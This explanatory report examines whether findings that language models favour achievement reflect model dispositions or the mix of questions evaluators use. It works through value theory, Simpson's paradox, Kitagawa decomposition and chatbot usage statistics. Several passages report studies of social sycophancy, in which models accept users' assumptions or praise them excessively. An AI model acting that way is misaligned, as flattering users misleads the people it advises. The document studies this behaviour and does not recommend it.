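# How prompt selection and users' questions affect claims that language models favour achievement

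## What does it mean to say that a model puts achievement first?

Large language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these chatbots what to do about jobs, partners, illness and money, so researchers have begun to measure which values the answers favour. In several studies, growth or professionalism came first. This result may come from the models, or from the questions they were asked if many of those were about careers and goals.

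An answer about achievement is better evidence that a model puts achievement first when the question leaves the goal open. Suppose one person asks "How do I get ahead at work?" and another asks "What makes a life go well?", and both receive an answer about setting goals, building skills and earning recognition. The answer about work is hardly evidence of anything peculiar to the model, because the user had already picked the goal and any competent adviser would mention skills and recognition. In reply to the question about a good life, the model could have written about friendship, health or faith instead.

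Let D be the hypothesis that the model leans towards achievement whatever the topic, and let A be the event that it gives an achievement answer. How much A should raise confidence in D depends on the ratio P(A | D) / P(A | not D). For the question about work, both probabilities are close to 1, so the ratio is close to 1 and confidence in D should stay about the same. For the question about a life, a model without the lean would give A less often, so the ratio is above 1 and the answer is some evidence for D. It is weak evidence on its own, since a slightly different wording might produce an answer about friendship.

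Here, "achievement default" means a model's tendency to treat work, goals or accomplishment as the measure of success when the user has not asked it to. That last condition matters most, because it excludes cases where the user wanted to get ahead at work.

Labelling answers in bulk makes it easy to overlook how the question shaped them. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label the values in real conversations with Claude. One of its examples is a user who complains that their role at work doesn't suit them. If the assistant suggests treating the mismatch as a chance to build new skills, the label is "professional growth". That label describes the answer fairly, but the user's complaint had already made work the topic.

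### Three claims under one name

"This model puts achievement first" can mean at least three things:

1. The assistant works in a professional and efficient way.
2. When a user faces a dilemma, the assistant recommends the ambitious option.
3. When a user asks about success or a good life, the assistant describes accomplishment.

Professionalism is a way of working, and professional writing can carry any message. For example, an assistant can draft a thorough, well-organised letter in which a woman turns down a promotion to look after her father. A labelling model would be right to tag the draft as professional, but the tag would not show how the assistant ranks careers against families. It is easy to mistake professionalism for a preference for achievement, partly because the vocabulary overlaps. Psychologists use "capable", for instance, as one of the words to measure achievement in people.

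Dilemmas come closer to showing what a model puts first, because the model has to give something up. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how talking to a chatbot shifts people's priorities, includes a typical case in which someone is offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner prefers the city where they live now. A model that recommends the job has favoured the ambitious option, but the recommendation could reflect different values, since the money might pay off a debt, the move might be an escape from a dull town, or the title might impress people.

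Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Growth First, Care Second?*, where they gave three models dilemmas from Reddit advice forums. The models had to choose one of two options without explanation, a format called forced choice. GPT-4o had separately assigned a single core value to each option. In one dilemma about whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, the labels were "Fulfillment" and "Stability". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real option can serve several values at once. Choosing the city therefore shows that the model preferred the city, but the conclusion that it preferred fulfillment depends on the label.

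A description of the good life is a claim about the standard for judging lives, and a model can favour achievement in that description but not in its advice, or the reverse. It might write that a good life consists in accomplishing worthwhile things and still tell an exhausted user to refuse a promotion. Or it might recommend taking the promotion nine times out of ten, because the users seemed to want it, and never mention careers when asked what makes life worth living.

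The values that lead a model's profile can depend on how researchers test it. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) took a shared set of 5,144 situations and had models rate possible responses one at a time, choose between pairs of responses, and write free answers. The two leading values for the model GLM-4.7 were stimulation and benevolence in the ratings, self-direction and benevolence in the choices, and security and achievement in the free answers. A researcher would therefore report achievement as a leading value only if they used the free answers. This is one model, and the profiles depend on the program that assigned the value labels. The researchers also didn't ask what a good life is in any of the three formats, so even the free answers are only indirect evidence about a model's view of a good life.

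If a model ranked achievement above everything else, we would expect to see that both in how it resolves dilemmas and in its descriptions. Finding it in both would make a stronger case than finding it in only one, and finding it in one doesn't justify assuming it in the other.

### Where achievement ends and growth begins

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the theory of values that most of this research borrows. It treats values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. The original version has ten of them. Four matter most for the argument about achievement, given here in paraphrase from Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*:

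- Achievement is personal success, gained by showing competence that meets social standards.
- Self-direction is independence in thought and action, as in choosing, creating and exploring.
- Benevolence is care for the welfare of the people one deals with often.
- Security is the safety and stability of society, of relationships and of oneself.

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values rest on similar motives and are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Achievement sits beside power, and both lie across from benevolence and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. Schwartz's reasoning is that seeking success for oneself often gets in the way of helping others. Self-direction sits beside stimulation (the taste for novelty and excitement) and across from security.

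The word "growth" could refer to either self-direction or achievement, since a promotion is growth and so is learning the cello at sixty. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) give the clearest guidance in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, which divides the circle of values into nineteen narrower ones. One of these is a form of self-direction, defined as the freedom to cultivate one's own ideas and abilities. They connect self-direction to mastery motivation, in which people measure their competence against their own standard. They connect achievement to performance motivation, and they narrowed its definition to the wish to have others judge one successful. So a cellist who practises alone for the pleasure of getting better is expressing self-direction, while practising for a diploma to display is nearer achievement.

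On this reading, growth belongs closer to self-direction, and Chen and colleagues sort their data the same way. Their category "Exploration & Growth" corresponds to Schwartz's openness to change, which includes self-direction, while "Achievement & Impact" corresponds to self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power. A headline that models favour growth therefore does not by itself show that they favour achievement.

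Achievement is still hard to separate from mastery. Schwartz and colleagues concede that people who filled in the earlier questionnaires may have read some achievement items as being about mastery. A label such as "professional growth" could also mean either, since people learn new skills at work both because they enjoy it and because they want a promotion. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, uses "growth" in another sense, for values that people pursue when they are free of anxiety. These include self-direction and benevolence, while achievement only partly belongs. Anyone reading that a model prefers "growth" has to check which of these meanings the labels carried.

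In Schwartz's theory, a value's importance is relative to that of the others, so a model whose answers are warm about achievement puts it first only if they are less warm about the alternatives. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared samples from 13 nations and found that people, on average, put benevolence, self-direction and universalism at the top and achievement in the middle. Achievement doesn't come first in every test of a model either. In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince gave GPT-4o-mini a Schwartz questionnaire with all the items in a single prompt, and achievement had the twelfth-highest average of the nineteen values.

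### From an answer to a disposition

An expressed value is a value that a reader or a labelling model identifies in an answer. Huang and colleagues deliberately study expressed values, judging them from observable patterns in responses and making no claim about the model's intrinsic properties. A disposition is a tendency of the model that persists across topics, wordings and answer formats. Every disposition must appear as expressed values somewhere, but a model can express a value often without having the disposition if users often bring the subject up. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) similarly distinguishes the values that a model expresses intrinsically from those that it expresses because of a prompt.

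Researchers disagree about whether language models have dispositions, but they largely agree that a disposition would have to hold across different contexts. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, hold that a profile describes a model only to the extent that it stays consistent across items, framings and tasks. They tested 56 models on personality and attitudes to risk, and found that the profiles changed with the choice of items. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, define a model's values as a stable preference structure that its judgments reflect across diverse contexts, and conclude that models do have one.

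A value that a model expresses may not reflect a disposition, because the pattern in its answers may come from a confound. A confound is a third factor, here the content of the questions, whose effect can be wrongly credited to the model. Survey researchers had earlier found the same problem in surveys of people. A well-known four-item test sorts respondents into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "post-materialists", who care more about freedom and self-expression. One item concerned fighting rising prices. Schwartz reports that when researchers replaced it with an item about creating more jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. A researcher who compared two surveys without noticing the swap would have wrongly reported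 a change in people's values.

For chatbots, the equivalent of the swapped item is the question mix, which is the share of each topic and task in a set of prompts or conversations. An evaluator who writes a test chooses the mix, while the mix in a sample of real conversations depends on what users ask.

### Two explanations and what each predicts

One explanation for the reported lean towards achievement is that models are disposed to treat accomplishment as the measure of success, more or less regardless of what people ask. Another is that models mostly answer in the terms of the question, and researchers have been counting answers to questions about work. Either would produce a high overall count of achievement answers, so the count alone can't show which is right. A better test is to change the questions, because achievement answers should become less common on questions that aren't about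 work if the second explanation is right, but not if the first is.

| Change to the questions | Prediction if the model has the disposition | Prediction if the question mix produces the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer about careers, more about family, health or leisure | The overall share of achievement answers stays roughly level | The share falls along with the share of career questions |
| Same topic, but the user states a different goal, such as more time at home | Accomplishment keeps coming back into the answer | The answer follows the new goal |
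| An open question about a good life, with no hint of a preferred answer | Accomplishment leads, and more often than in people's own answers | Accomplishment appears about as often as in people's answers |

Zhang and colleagues offer the best evidence that models carry something stable from one context to the next. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models across 625 scenarios, and found that the profiles of the more advanced models clustered tightly, away from those of any human population. They also describe a model's expressed values as the joint product of its trained weights (the "prior") and its prompt (the "environment"), which the model's step-by-step reasoning combines. In those terms, the dispute is over how much of the finding that models favour achievement comes from the prior and how much from the environment.

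But a model can have a stable core of values without ranking achievement first. Of the 22 models whose profiles Zhang and colleagues list, five rank achievement first and eleven rank stimulation first. They also compared ways of shifting values in two small models, and changing the prompt was enough to shift achievement in both. This is roughly what one would expect if the environment strongly influenced the values a model expresses, though two small models are weak evidence about the large ones that most people use.

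No known study has changed the mix of questions while holding everything else fixed and then counted the answers that favour achievement. Any choice between the two explanations is therefore an inference from related research on growth, professionalism, personality and values in general.

One case fits neither column of the table. A model might push promotions harder than a human adviser would, but only when the user has asked about a career. This tendency is limited to one topic, so it isn't a disposition in the sense defined above. The mix of questions can't fully explain it either, because a human adviser given the same questions would have answered differently. Detecting it requires a human baseline, meaning the answers people give to the same questions under the same conditions. For someone deciding whether to take the job in the other city, this tendency would matter just as much as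 a general one.

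## How can the choice of questions alone produce an achievement default?

Simple arithmetic shows how far the question mix alone can move a model's score for achievement.

Divide the questions by topic. For each topic t, let w_t be the topic's share of all the questions, and let r_t be the proportion of questions on that topic to which the model gives an achievement answer. The overall rate R is then

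R = Σ w_t × r_t

The overall rate is the sum, across topics, of each topic's share of the question mix multiplied by its rate. In a purpose-built test, the evaluator sets the shares through prompt selection, which means choosing the prompts and how to word them. The model affects only the rates, which also depend on how the questions are worded.

### How one model can get two scores

The rates and the career-heavy mix in this example are made up. The shares for careers, health and relationships in the broad mix come from real conversations with a chatbot.

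| Topic | Share in career-heavy mix | Share in broad mix | Model A's rate | Model B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers | 60% | 26% | 70% | 75% |
| Health | 10% | 27% | 20% | 25% |
| Relationships | 10% | 12% | 15% | 20% |
| Other | 20% | 35% | 10% | 15% |

On the career-heavy mix, Model A scores (0.60 × 0.70) + (0.10 × 0.20) + (0.10 × 0.15) + (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.475, or 47.5%. Career questions contribute 42 of those 47.5 points. On the broad mix, the same rates for each topic give 28.9%. A weighted average can fall anywhere from the lowest rate to the highest, depending on the weights, so an evaluator could give Model A any score from 10% to 70% just by changing the mix.

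The mix can also determine which value ranks first, so two evaluators could honestly report opposite findings about the same model. Suppose Model A gives answers about caring for others to 10% of career questions, 40% of health questions, 70% of relationship questions and 30% of the rest (also made-up numbers). Care then scores 23.0% on the career-heavy mix, far behind achievement. On the broad mix it scores 32.3%, ahead of achievement's 28.9%.

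The mix of questions can also reverse a comparison between models. Model B's rate of achievement answers is 5 percentage points higher than Model A's on every topic. If one team tests Model A on the career-heavy mix and another tests Model B on the broad mix, the published scores will be 47.5% for A and 33.9% for B. A reader would conclude that Model B is less centred on achievement, when it is more so on every topic.

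Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A higher proportion of known cases died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the proportion was higher in China. Italy's cases included more old people, who were more likely to die in either country. In the invented example, topic plays the role of age. Topic moves the rate by up to 60 points and the choice of model moves it by only 5, so a change in the mix of topics easily outweighs the difference between the models.

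A full reversal can happen only if the topic affects the answers and the models get different mixes of questions. Giving both models the same questions therefore rules it out. Model B would score higher than Model A on either mix, by 52.5% to 47.5% on the career-heavy one and by 33.9% to 28.9% on the broad one. Full reversals are probably uncommon. Simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy put their probability at under 3%, although that figure depends on assumptions about how the data arise, and evaluators don't choose their questions at random. Smaller distortions can occur even when both models get the same questions. Testing both on the career-heavy mix would rank them correctly but make both seem to favour achievement far more than they would on the broad mix.

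Real tests of language models show both effects of the mix, although the clearest examples measure ability. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes an experiment that repeatedly drew 1,000 questions from one large English pool, using four methods that produced different mixes of subjects. A model's accuracy varied by 3.39 percentage points on average across the methods, and its rank changed significantly in about half of the comparisons. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reports that, for 15 models on a test of 57 school and university subjects, changing the weights of the subjects changed the scores but not the ranking.

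The claim that models put achievement first is about how often achievement appears compared with other values, and that can change with the choice of questions even if the ranking of models stays the same. The shifts could also be much larger than 3 points, because their size depends on how far the rates differ between topics. How often a model mentions accomplishment probably differs more between questions about promotions and questions about insomnia than its accuracy does between two school subjects, but no known study has measured that difference.

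Pooling results can hide a pattern as well as create one. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model to be less biased about one characteristic made it more biased about others. The pooled results showed no such effect, but separating the contexts showed that bias had worsened significantly in ambiguous ones for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. So a model's overall rate of achievement answers, whether low or high, doesn't show whether it favours achievement on a particular topic.

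### Splitting the gap into a mix part and a model part

Model A's 47.5% on the career-heavy mix is 13.6 points above Model B's 33.9% on the broad mix. How much of that gap comes from the questions rather than the models?

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for such problems in 1955. Demographers wanted to know how much of the difference between two places' death rates came from one place having an older population. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out Kitagawa's formula, which splits the gap between two overall rates into two sums. With topics in place of age groups, they are:

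- Mix part = Σ (difference between the two shares) × (average of the two rates)
- Model part = Σ (average of the two shares) × (difference between the two rates)

Careers make up 60% of Model A's test and 26% of Model B's, a difference of 34 points. The models' rates on careers are 70% and 75%, which average 72.5%. Multiplying 0.34 by 72.5 gives the careers contribution to the mix part, 24.7 points. The other topics contribute negative numbers because they have smaller shares in Model A's test.

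| Topic | Difference in share (points) | Average rate | Contribution to mix part (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careers | +34 | 72.5% | +24.7 |
| Health | −17 | 22.5% | −3.8 |
| Relationships | −2 | 17.5% | −0.4 |
| Other | −15 | 12.5% | −1.9 |
| Total | 0 | | +18.6 |

The model part is −5.0 points, because Model A's rate is 5 points below Model B's on every topic and the average shares add up to 1. If the two models had behaved identically, the question mixes alone would have put Model A's score 18.6 points ahead. Model B's stronger lean towards achievement reduced that gap to 13.6 points.

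Kitagawa used averages because the effect of a change in mix can depend on which model's rates are used. It doesn't here, since Model B's rate is higher by the same amount in every category. But suppose Model B matched Model A on everything except careers, where its rate was 90%. Moving from the broad mix to the career-heavy one would then add 18.6 points at Model A's rates and 25.4 points at Model B's. Kitagawa's formula takes the midpoint, 22.0, which makes the model part −8.6. Kitagawa also described a version that reports the overlap between the two parts as a third component. Neither version is more correct, so the two parts are best read as a way to account for the gap, and small differences in them don't mean much.

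Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only the shares and rates for each group, not individual records. A company could therefore publish a table of topics, shares and rates, and outsiders could apply the method without seeing anyone's private conversations.

### Topics, wording and stated goals

Questions can push a result towards achievement through the topics the evaluator includes, wording that assumes a goal, and goals the user states.

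In the worked example, the choice of topics produces the achievement default. An evaluator can tilt a test this way without noticing, because the name of a question set is a poor guide to its contents. In the English tests that *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* covers, 65.1% of the questions fell outside the subjects their test advertised. A collection of "everyday dilemmas" might likewise be largely about jobs, particularly if it came from a forum where people discuss work.

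The wording of a question can favour achievement even when the topic stays the same. "How can I be more productive?" and "How should I spend my free days this month?" would both fit under a label such as "time management". The first presupposes that the user ought to be more productive, while the second could get an answer about productivity, seeing friends or sleeping.

Models seem to accept such assumptions more readily than people do. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, collected 3,027 personal questions that people had already answered, put them to eight models, and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply accepted the assumptions in the question. The models accepted them in 90% of their replies on average, and the humans in 60%. One user, who had suffered some bad falls on a longboard and nearly been hit by a car, asked how to become more fearless. A human replied that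 this fear was normal and even a valuable friend. GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence.

Models would presumably treat a question about becoming more productive the same way, supplying techniques where some people would ask whether the user needed a rest. This is an inference, since Cheng and colleagues did not single out questions about achievement. The 60% figure for humans also means that much of the effect would appear whoever answered. The models' extra 30 points reflect a readiness to accept the user's assumptions, whatever those are, so a model with this habit should be just as quick to help someone who asks how to care less about work.

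How often a chatbot accepts the user's framing can depend on how people reach it. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same 1,000 accounts of personal conflicts to four chatbots through their consumer websites and through the programming interfaces that developers use. ChatGPT accepted the user's framing 29.9 percentage points more often on its website. Gemini did so 4.5 points less often, and DeepSeek showed no clear difference. Researchers mostly use the programming interfaces, so their tests of ChatGPT could underestimate how much a loaded question shapes the answers the public gets.

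In OpenAI's tests of political bias, changing a question's wording changed the results even when the topic stayed the same. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. Its models stayed close to objective on the neutral and slightly slanted versions but showed moderate bias on the charged ones. When OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, it estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias, which it attributes partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions. An evaluator who used only the charged questions would have got a very different impression of the same models.

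Stable answers across paraphrases of a prompt are a good sign for a test, but they can't show whether all the versions share the same built-in goal. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that models' decisions in value-related scenarios hardly changed across five wordings of the prompt, while their descriptions of their own values changed moderately. Language models wrote the rewordings as paraphrases, with instructions to make the prompt clearer. A paraphrase of "How should I spend my free days?" doesn't introduce the assumption that the days should be productive, so these results don't rule out an achievement default produced by the choice of questions.

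The third way is for users to state their own goals. Someone might write "I want to make partner before I'm forty" and then ask whether to go to a cousin's wedding. The question is about family and its wording is neutral, but a labelling model would probably tag an answer that weighs the wedding against the partnership as being about achievement. Such an answer isn't an achievement default, because the user supplied that standard.

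In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested how far a prompt can redirect the values that ten recent models express. In one scenario, a government proposes mass surveillance to prevent terrorism, and the model has to argue as a security official, as a civil-rights activist, or with no assigned role. For each of ten values, they checked whether the model expressed the value most in the role that favours it, less with no role, and least in the opposing role. That order held strictly in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. The prompt's influence had limits. Under high stakes and time pressure, for instance, the models moved away from pleasure and towards security and goals. Telling a model to play a role also pushes it much harder than a passing remark about making partner does.

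In one test in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered questions with or without information about the user's values. Without it, the rank correlation between the user's ranking of values and the values in the answers was close to zero, at 0.064. Adding a few of the user's values to the prompt, selected to suit each question, raised it to 0.354. The effect is clear but moderate, and it leaves plenty of room for other influences, including the model's own tendencies.

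### What reweighting can and can't repair

Reweighting means recalculating the overall rate from the rates for each topic, using a different question mix. Applying the broad mix's topic shares to Model A's rates from the career-heavy test gives an overall rate of 28.9%, without asking the model any new questions.

Survey researchers routinely correct an unbalanced sample by reweighting its groups, a method called post-stratification, and some evaluators of language models do the same. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) describes rewriting test questions in different styles. Some rewrites failed a check against the original, and the failure rate varied with difficulty, so the remaining set could contain too many easy questions. The paper corrects for this by grouping the questions by difficulty and giving each group the weight it had in the original test.

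If a test contains no questions about relationships, reweighting can't show how the model answers them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) makes the general point that one can compare two sets of cases only where they overlap. The problem is milder when a topic has only a few questions. In a 200-question test with the career-heavy mix, only 20 questions would be about health, so a rate of 20% would have a standard error of about 9 points. Applying the broad mix would then nearly triple the weight of that imprecise rate in the total.

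The more serious limitation is that reweighting by topic corrects only for the choice of topics. Wording and stated goals also affect the rate within each topic, and changing the weights does not remove those effects. Suppose half of the career questions in Model A's test assume a goal, as in "How do I get promoted faster?", and 95% of these get an achievement answer. The other half are open, as in "What should I think about before changing jobs?", and 45% of these do. The average is the 70% in the table. A second evaluator who uses only open career questions will record a career rate of 45%, and Model A will score 32.5% on the career-heavy mix instead of 47.5%.

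Both tests have the same topics in the same proportions, so reweighting won't close this 15-point gap. Kitagawa's formula would be misleading because it would put the mix part at zero and attribute all 15 points to the model, even though the same model produced both scores. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which uses a related method to study ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, notes that the part of a gap left unexplained by recorded characteristics also includes the contribution of unobserved factors. The "model part" is a similar remainder, containing whatever the topic labels didn't capture.

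An evaluator could also label each question for whether it assumes a goal and whether the user states one, then reweight by topic and both labels. Four topics and two yes-or-no labels would make sixteen groups, many of them probably too small to give a reliable rate. It is usually better to balance the questions when writing the test than to correct an unbalanced one afterwards.

### When the questions in training are the cause

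The mix of questions in a test affects only the shares, w_t, but the mix in the training data can change the model itself, and with it the rates, r_t. If a developer trained a chatbot largely on conversations with career coaches, the chatbot might learn to bring up goals and progress even with someone who only wanted to talk about their garden. It would then have a real disposition towards achievement, even though an unbalanced set of questions had caused it.

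In the terms of Zhang and colleagues' study of 106 models, the training mix belongs to the "prior" and the test mix to the "environment". They attribute the narrow cluster of values among advanced models to the way developers train them, so training could plausibly also instil a preference for achievement. The evidence that training encourages models to accept users' assumptions is more direct. Cheng and colleagues found that preference datasets, the collections of better and worse answers that developers use to tune their models, implicitly reward socially sycophantic behaviour. A model trained on such data could give many achievement answers to goal-driven questions without having learned to prefer achievement.

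None of these studies measured how much of the training data concerns careers, so a learned achievement default is possible but has no direct evidence. If one exists, it should resemble Model B's extra 5 points, which appear on questions about health and relationships as well as careers, and remain however the mix of test questions changes.

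## How much of what people ask chatbots is about work and goals?

The shares for careers, health and relationships in the worked example's broad mix come from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops Claude. Anthropic drew a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. In 37,657 of these, or about 6%, a labelling model found that people were asking what they should do in their own lives, for example with a question beginning "Should I…?"

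Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% work and careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Most of the rest were about personal development, legal matters, parenting, ethics or spirituality.

Career questions make up 26% of the 37,657 conversations in which people ask Claude for guidance, or about 9,800 conversations, but that is only 1.5% of all 639,000. The 26% figure is the better comparison for a test of life advice, because the 94% of conversations that don't ask for guidance include tasks such as code reviews and meeting summaries. The share of career questions in the worked example's career-heavy mix is more than twice that 26%.

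The 26% figure for careers is slightly imprecise because Anthropic put each conversation in a single domain according to its most prominent topic. A question about giving up a job to follow a partner abroad could have counted as either career or relationships. Personal development was a separate domain, although a question about building better habits might be as likely to get an answer about achievement as one about a promotion. That domain was not among the four largest, so its share can't have been more than about 11%. Careers and personal development together would therefore make up between 26% and 37% of guidance.

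A bigger gap is that Anthropic excluded requests for objective information and general opinions. It would count "Should I leave my job to paint?" but not "Is it better to be successful or content?" The study therefore can't show how often people ask what a good life is, where a default towards achievement would be easiest to see. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) comes closer. It found people discussing existence and meaning as well as job searches, but it gives no separate share for those topics.

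### Three counts of advice

Anthropic has published three figures on advice that use different definitions: 2.9% in June 2025, about 6% in April 2026 and 11% in June 2026. The differences in definition could account for most of this nearly fourfold rise.

The 2.9% figure covers "affective" conversations, meaning personal exchanges that people begin out of emotional or psychological need. Anthropic included coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay in this group. A practical question about credit card debt would probably not count as affective, but it would count as personal guidance in the 2026 study.

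The 11% comes from the June 2026 report of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) labelled each conversation by its main output, such as a document, an explanation or guidance. More than 80% of the conversations that produced guidance were personal, and the rest were for work or coursework. The personal ones alone make up about 9% of all conversations, well above 6%. The sample also included Cowork, a product for longer tasks that Claude can do with little supervision.

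The studies also differ in how much weight they give heavy users. In a random sample of conversations, someone who talks to Claude forty times counts forty times as much as someone who tries it once, whereas filtering for unique users counts them equally. If heavy users mostly write code, random sampling of conversations will make guidance look rarer. That method still produced the highest figure of the three, so the wider definition of guidance probably accounts for much of the difference.

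### Work, coursework and personal use

The Economic Index also divides conversations by purpose. Anthropic classified 1 million conversations from one week in November 2025 for its January report, *Economic primitives* (2026), and did the same with conversations from a week in February for its March report, *Learning curves* (2026). The closest equivalent for ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard.

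| Product and month | Work | Coursework | Personal | All non-work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, November 2025 | 46% | 19% | 35% | 54% |
| Claude, February 2026 | about 46% | 12% | 42% | about 54% |
| ChatGPT, June 2024 | 47% | no separate count | no separate count | 53% |
| ChatGPT, June 2025 | 27% | no separate count | no separate count | 73% |

(The February figure for work is what remains after subtracting the other two.)

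The fairer comparison between Claude and ChatGPT is total non-work use, which is 54% for Claude and 73% for ChatGPT. Claude's 42% for personal use excludes coursework, whereas ChatGPT's 73% presumably includes it, because Chatterji and colleagues asked their labelling model only whether a message was likely to be part of someone's work or employment. They also counted requests for tutoring or teaching, which made up 10.2% of messages, but these include questions from adults curious about how black holes work, so they don't measure coursework.

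The figures still differ in what they classify. Chatterji and colleagues labelled one message from each sampled conversation, using up to ten earlier messages as context, whereas the Claude figures cover whole conversations. The dates also differ, but that probably doesn't explain why ChatGPT looks less work-related. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that ChatGPT use continued to shift away from work through December 2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other uses followed past trends in the first quarter of 2026, so a ChatGPT figure from the same month as Claude's would probably widen the gap.

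Work messages to ChatGPT rose from 213 million a day in June 2024 to 716 million a day in June 2025. Their share of all messages fell because other messages grew faster, from 238 million to 1.9 billion a day.

All these figures describe accounts that individuals manage for themselves. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which is updated regularly and now runs to September 2026, excludes company accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. The same caution applies to the figures for Claude. Anthropic found that 74% of the traffic was for work on the interface that developers use to build Claude into their own products.

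The work label seems fairly reliable. Chatterji and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of human annotators on 149 public messages. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.83 against the most common human label, while pairs of humans averaged 0.66. For the topic of a message, the model scored only 0.56 and pairs of humans 0.47. Evaluators can therefore trust the overall share of work messages more than the share of any particular topic.

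### Work is a poor stand-in for goals

Most work messages give a model little chance to recommend an ambitious life. Chatterji and colleagues found that in about 56% of them, users asked ChatGPT to produce something, most often a piece of writing, and in 35% they asked for information or advice. Their example of a work message is a request to rewrite a complaint to a human resources department. Even a very professional reply to that request would hardly amount to a view about what makes a life successful.

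Many requests outside work also involve goals. A request for a personal marathon training plan is clearly goal-directed, but it counts as non-work. The subject of a request also doesn't always show whether it is for work. In the November data, Anthropic classed only 64% of software development requests as work, along with 17% of requests for help with "personal life management".

The ChatGPT study has no category for career advice. Its instructions to the labelling model give happiness about a promotion as an example of "relationships and personal reflection" and put a cover letter for a job application under personal writing. The study's categories therefore can't be used to calculate a ChatGPT figure comparable to Claude's 1.5% for career guidance.

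Relationships are easier to compare, though only roughly, and they account for a small share of both ChatGPT and Claude use. Relationships and personal reflection make up 1.9% of all ChatGPT messages. On Claude, relationships make up 12% of guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of all conversations. The ChatGPT category is broader because it includes people who only want to mention that they are worried.

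Work accounts for between a quarter and a half of consumer use, depending on the product, while career guidance accounts for 1.5% of conversations with Claude. No published figure covers questions about goals in general. The 46% figure for work doesn't show that users' questions produce the achievement default, because most of those questions aren't about what to aim for. The career share of guidance, 26%, is more relevant, but nearly three-quarters of guidance is about other subjects.

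### Should a test match real use?

Evaluators have to choose a mix of prompts. A mix that copies real use measures exposure, meaning how often people receive answers that favour achievement. Weighting topics equally, or in some other way that doesn't favour careers, comes closer to measuring the model's disposition.

Rates and counts can point to different problems in the same data. In its guidance study, Anthropic also measured sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or praising people too much. It appeared in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. But relationships came up so much more often that they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, so Anthropic concentrated its training there.

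Exposure clearly matters if the worry is about social influence, because a model that praises ambition can change how people live only if it does so in reply to questions they ask. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of people using ChatGPT at more than 1 billion. At the June 2025 rate of 2.6 billion messages a day, even a 1.9% share for relationships and personal reflection is about 50 million messages daily. People also seem inclined to follow chatbots' advice. Anthropic cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, which found that people were very likely to do so whether the stakes were low or high.

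On this view, it hardly matters whether achievement first came up in the user's message or the model's reply, because someone who hears about promotions every day may come to care more about them either way.

That last step is the weak one. If a user has already decided to seek a promotion, an answer about how to get it may not change their priorities, and a friend or a careers book might have given the same answer. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked. In 22% of cases, people mentioned that they had also sought support elsewhere, including from family, friends and professionals. People have to see achievement answers to be influenced by them, but counting those answers doesn't measure their influence.

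Researchers who want their prompts to reflect real use must also choose which use to reflect. A mix that matches all conversations would contain many rewritten emails and very few decisions about whether to leave a job, even though one answer about leaving a job could matter more to someone than a hundred emails. For studying social influence, the mix of guidance conversations is probably the better choice, but it still describes an average user. Among ChatGPT users whose occupation Chatterji and colleagues could identify, 57% of messages from people in computing jobs were about work, compared with 40% from people in non-professional jobs, so the same model could expose these groups to quite different amounts of career talk.

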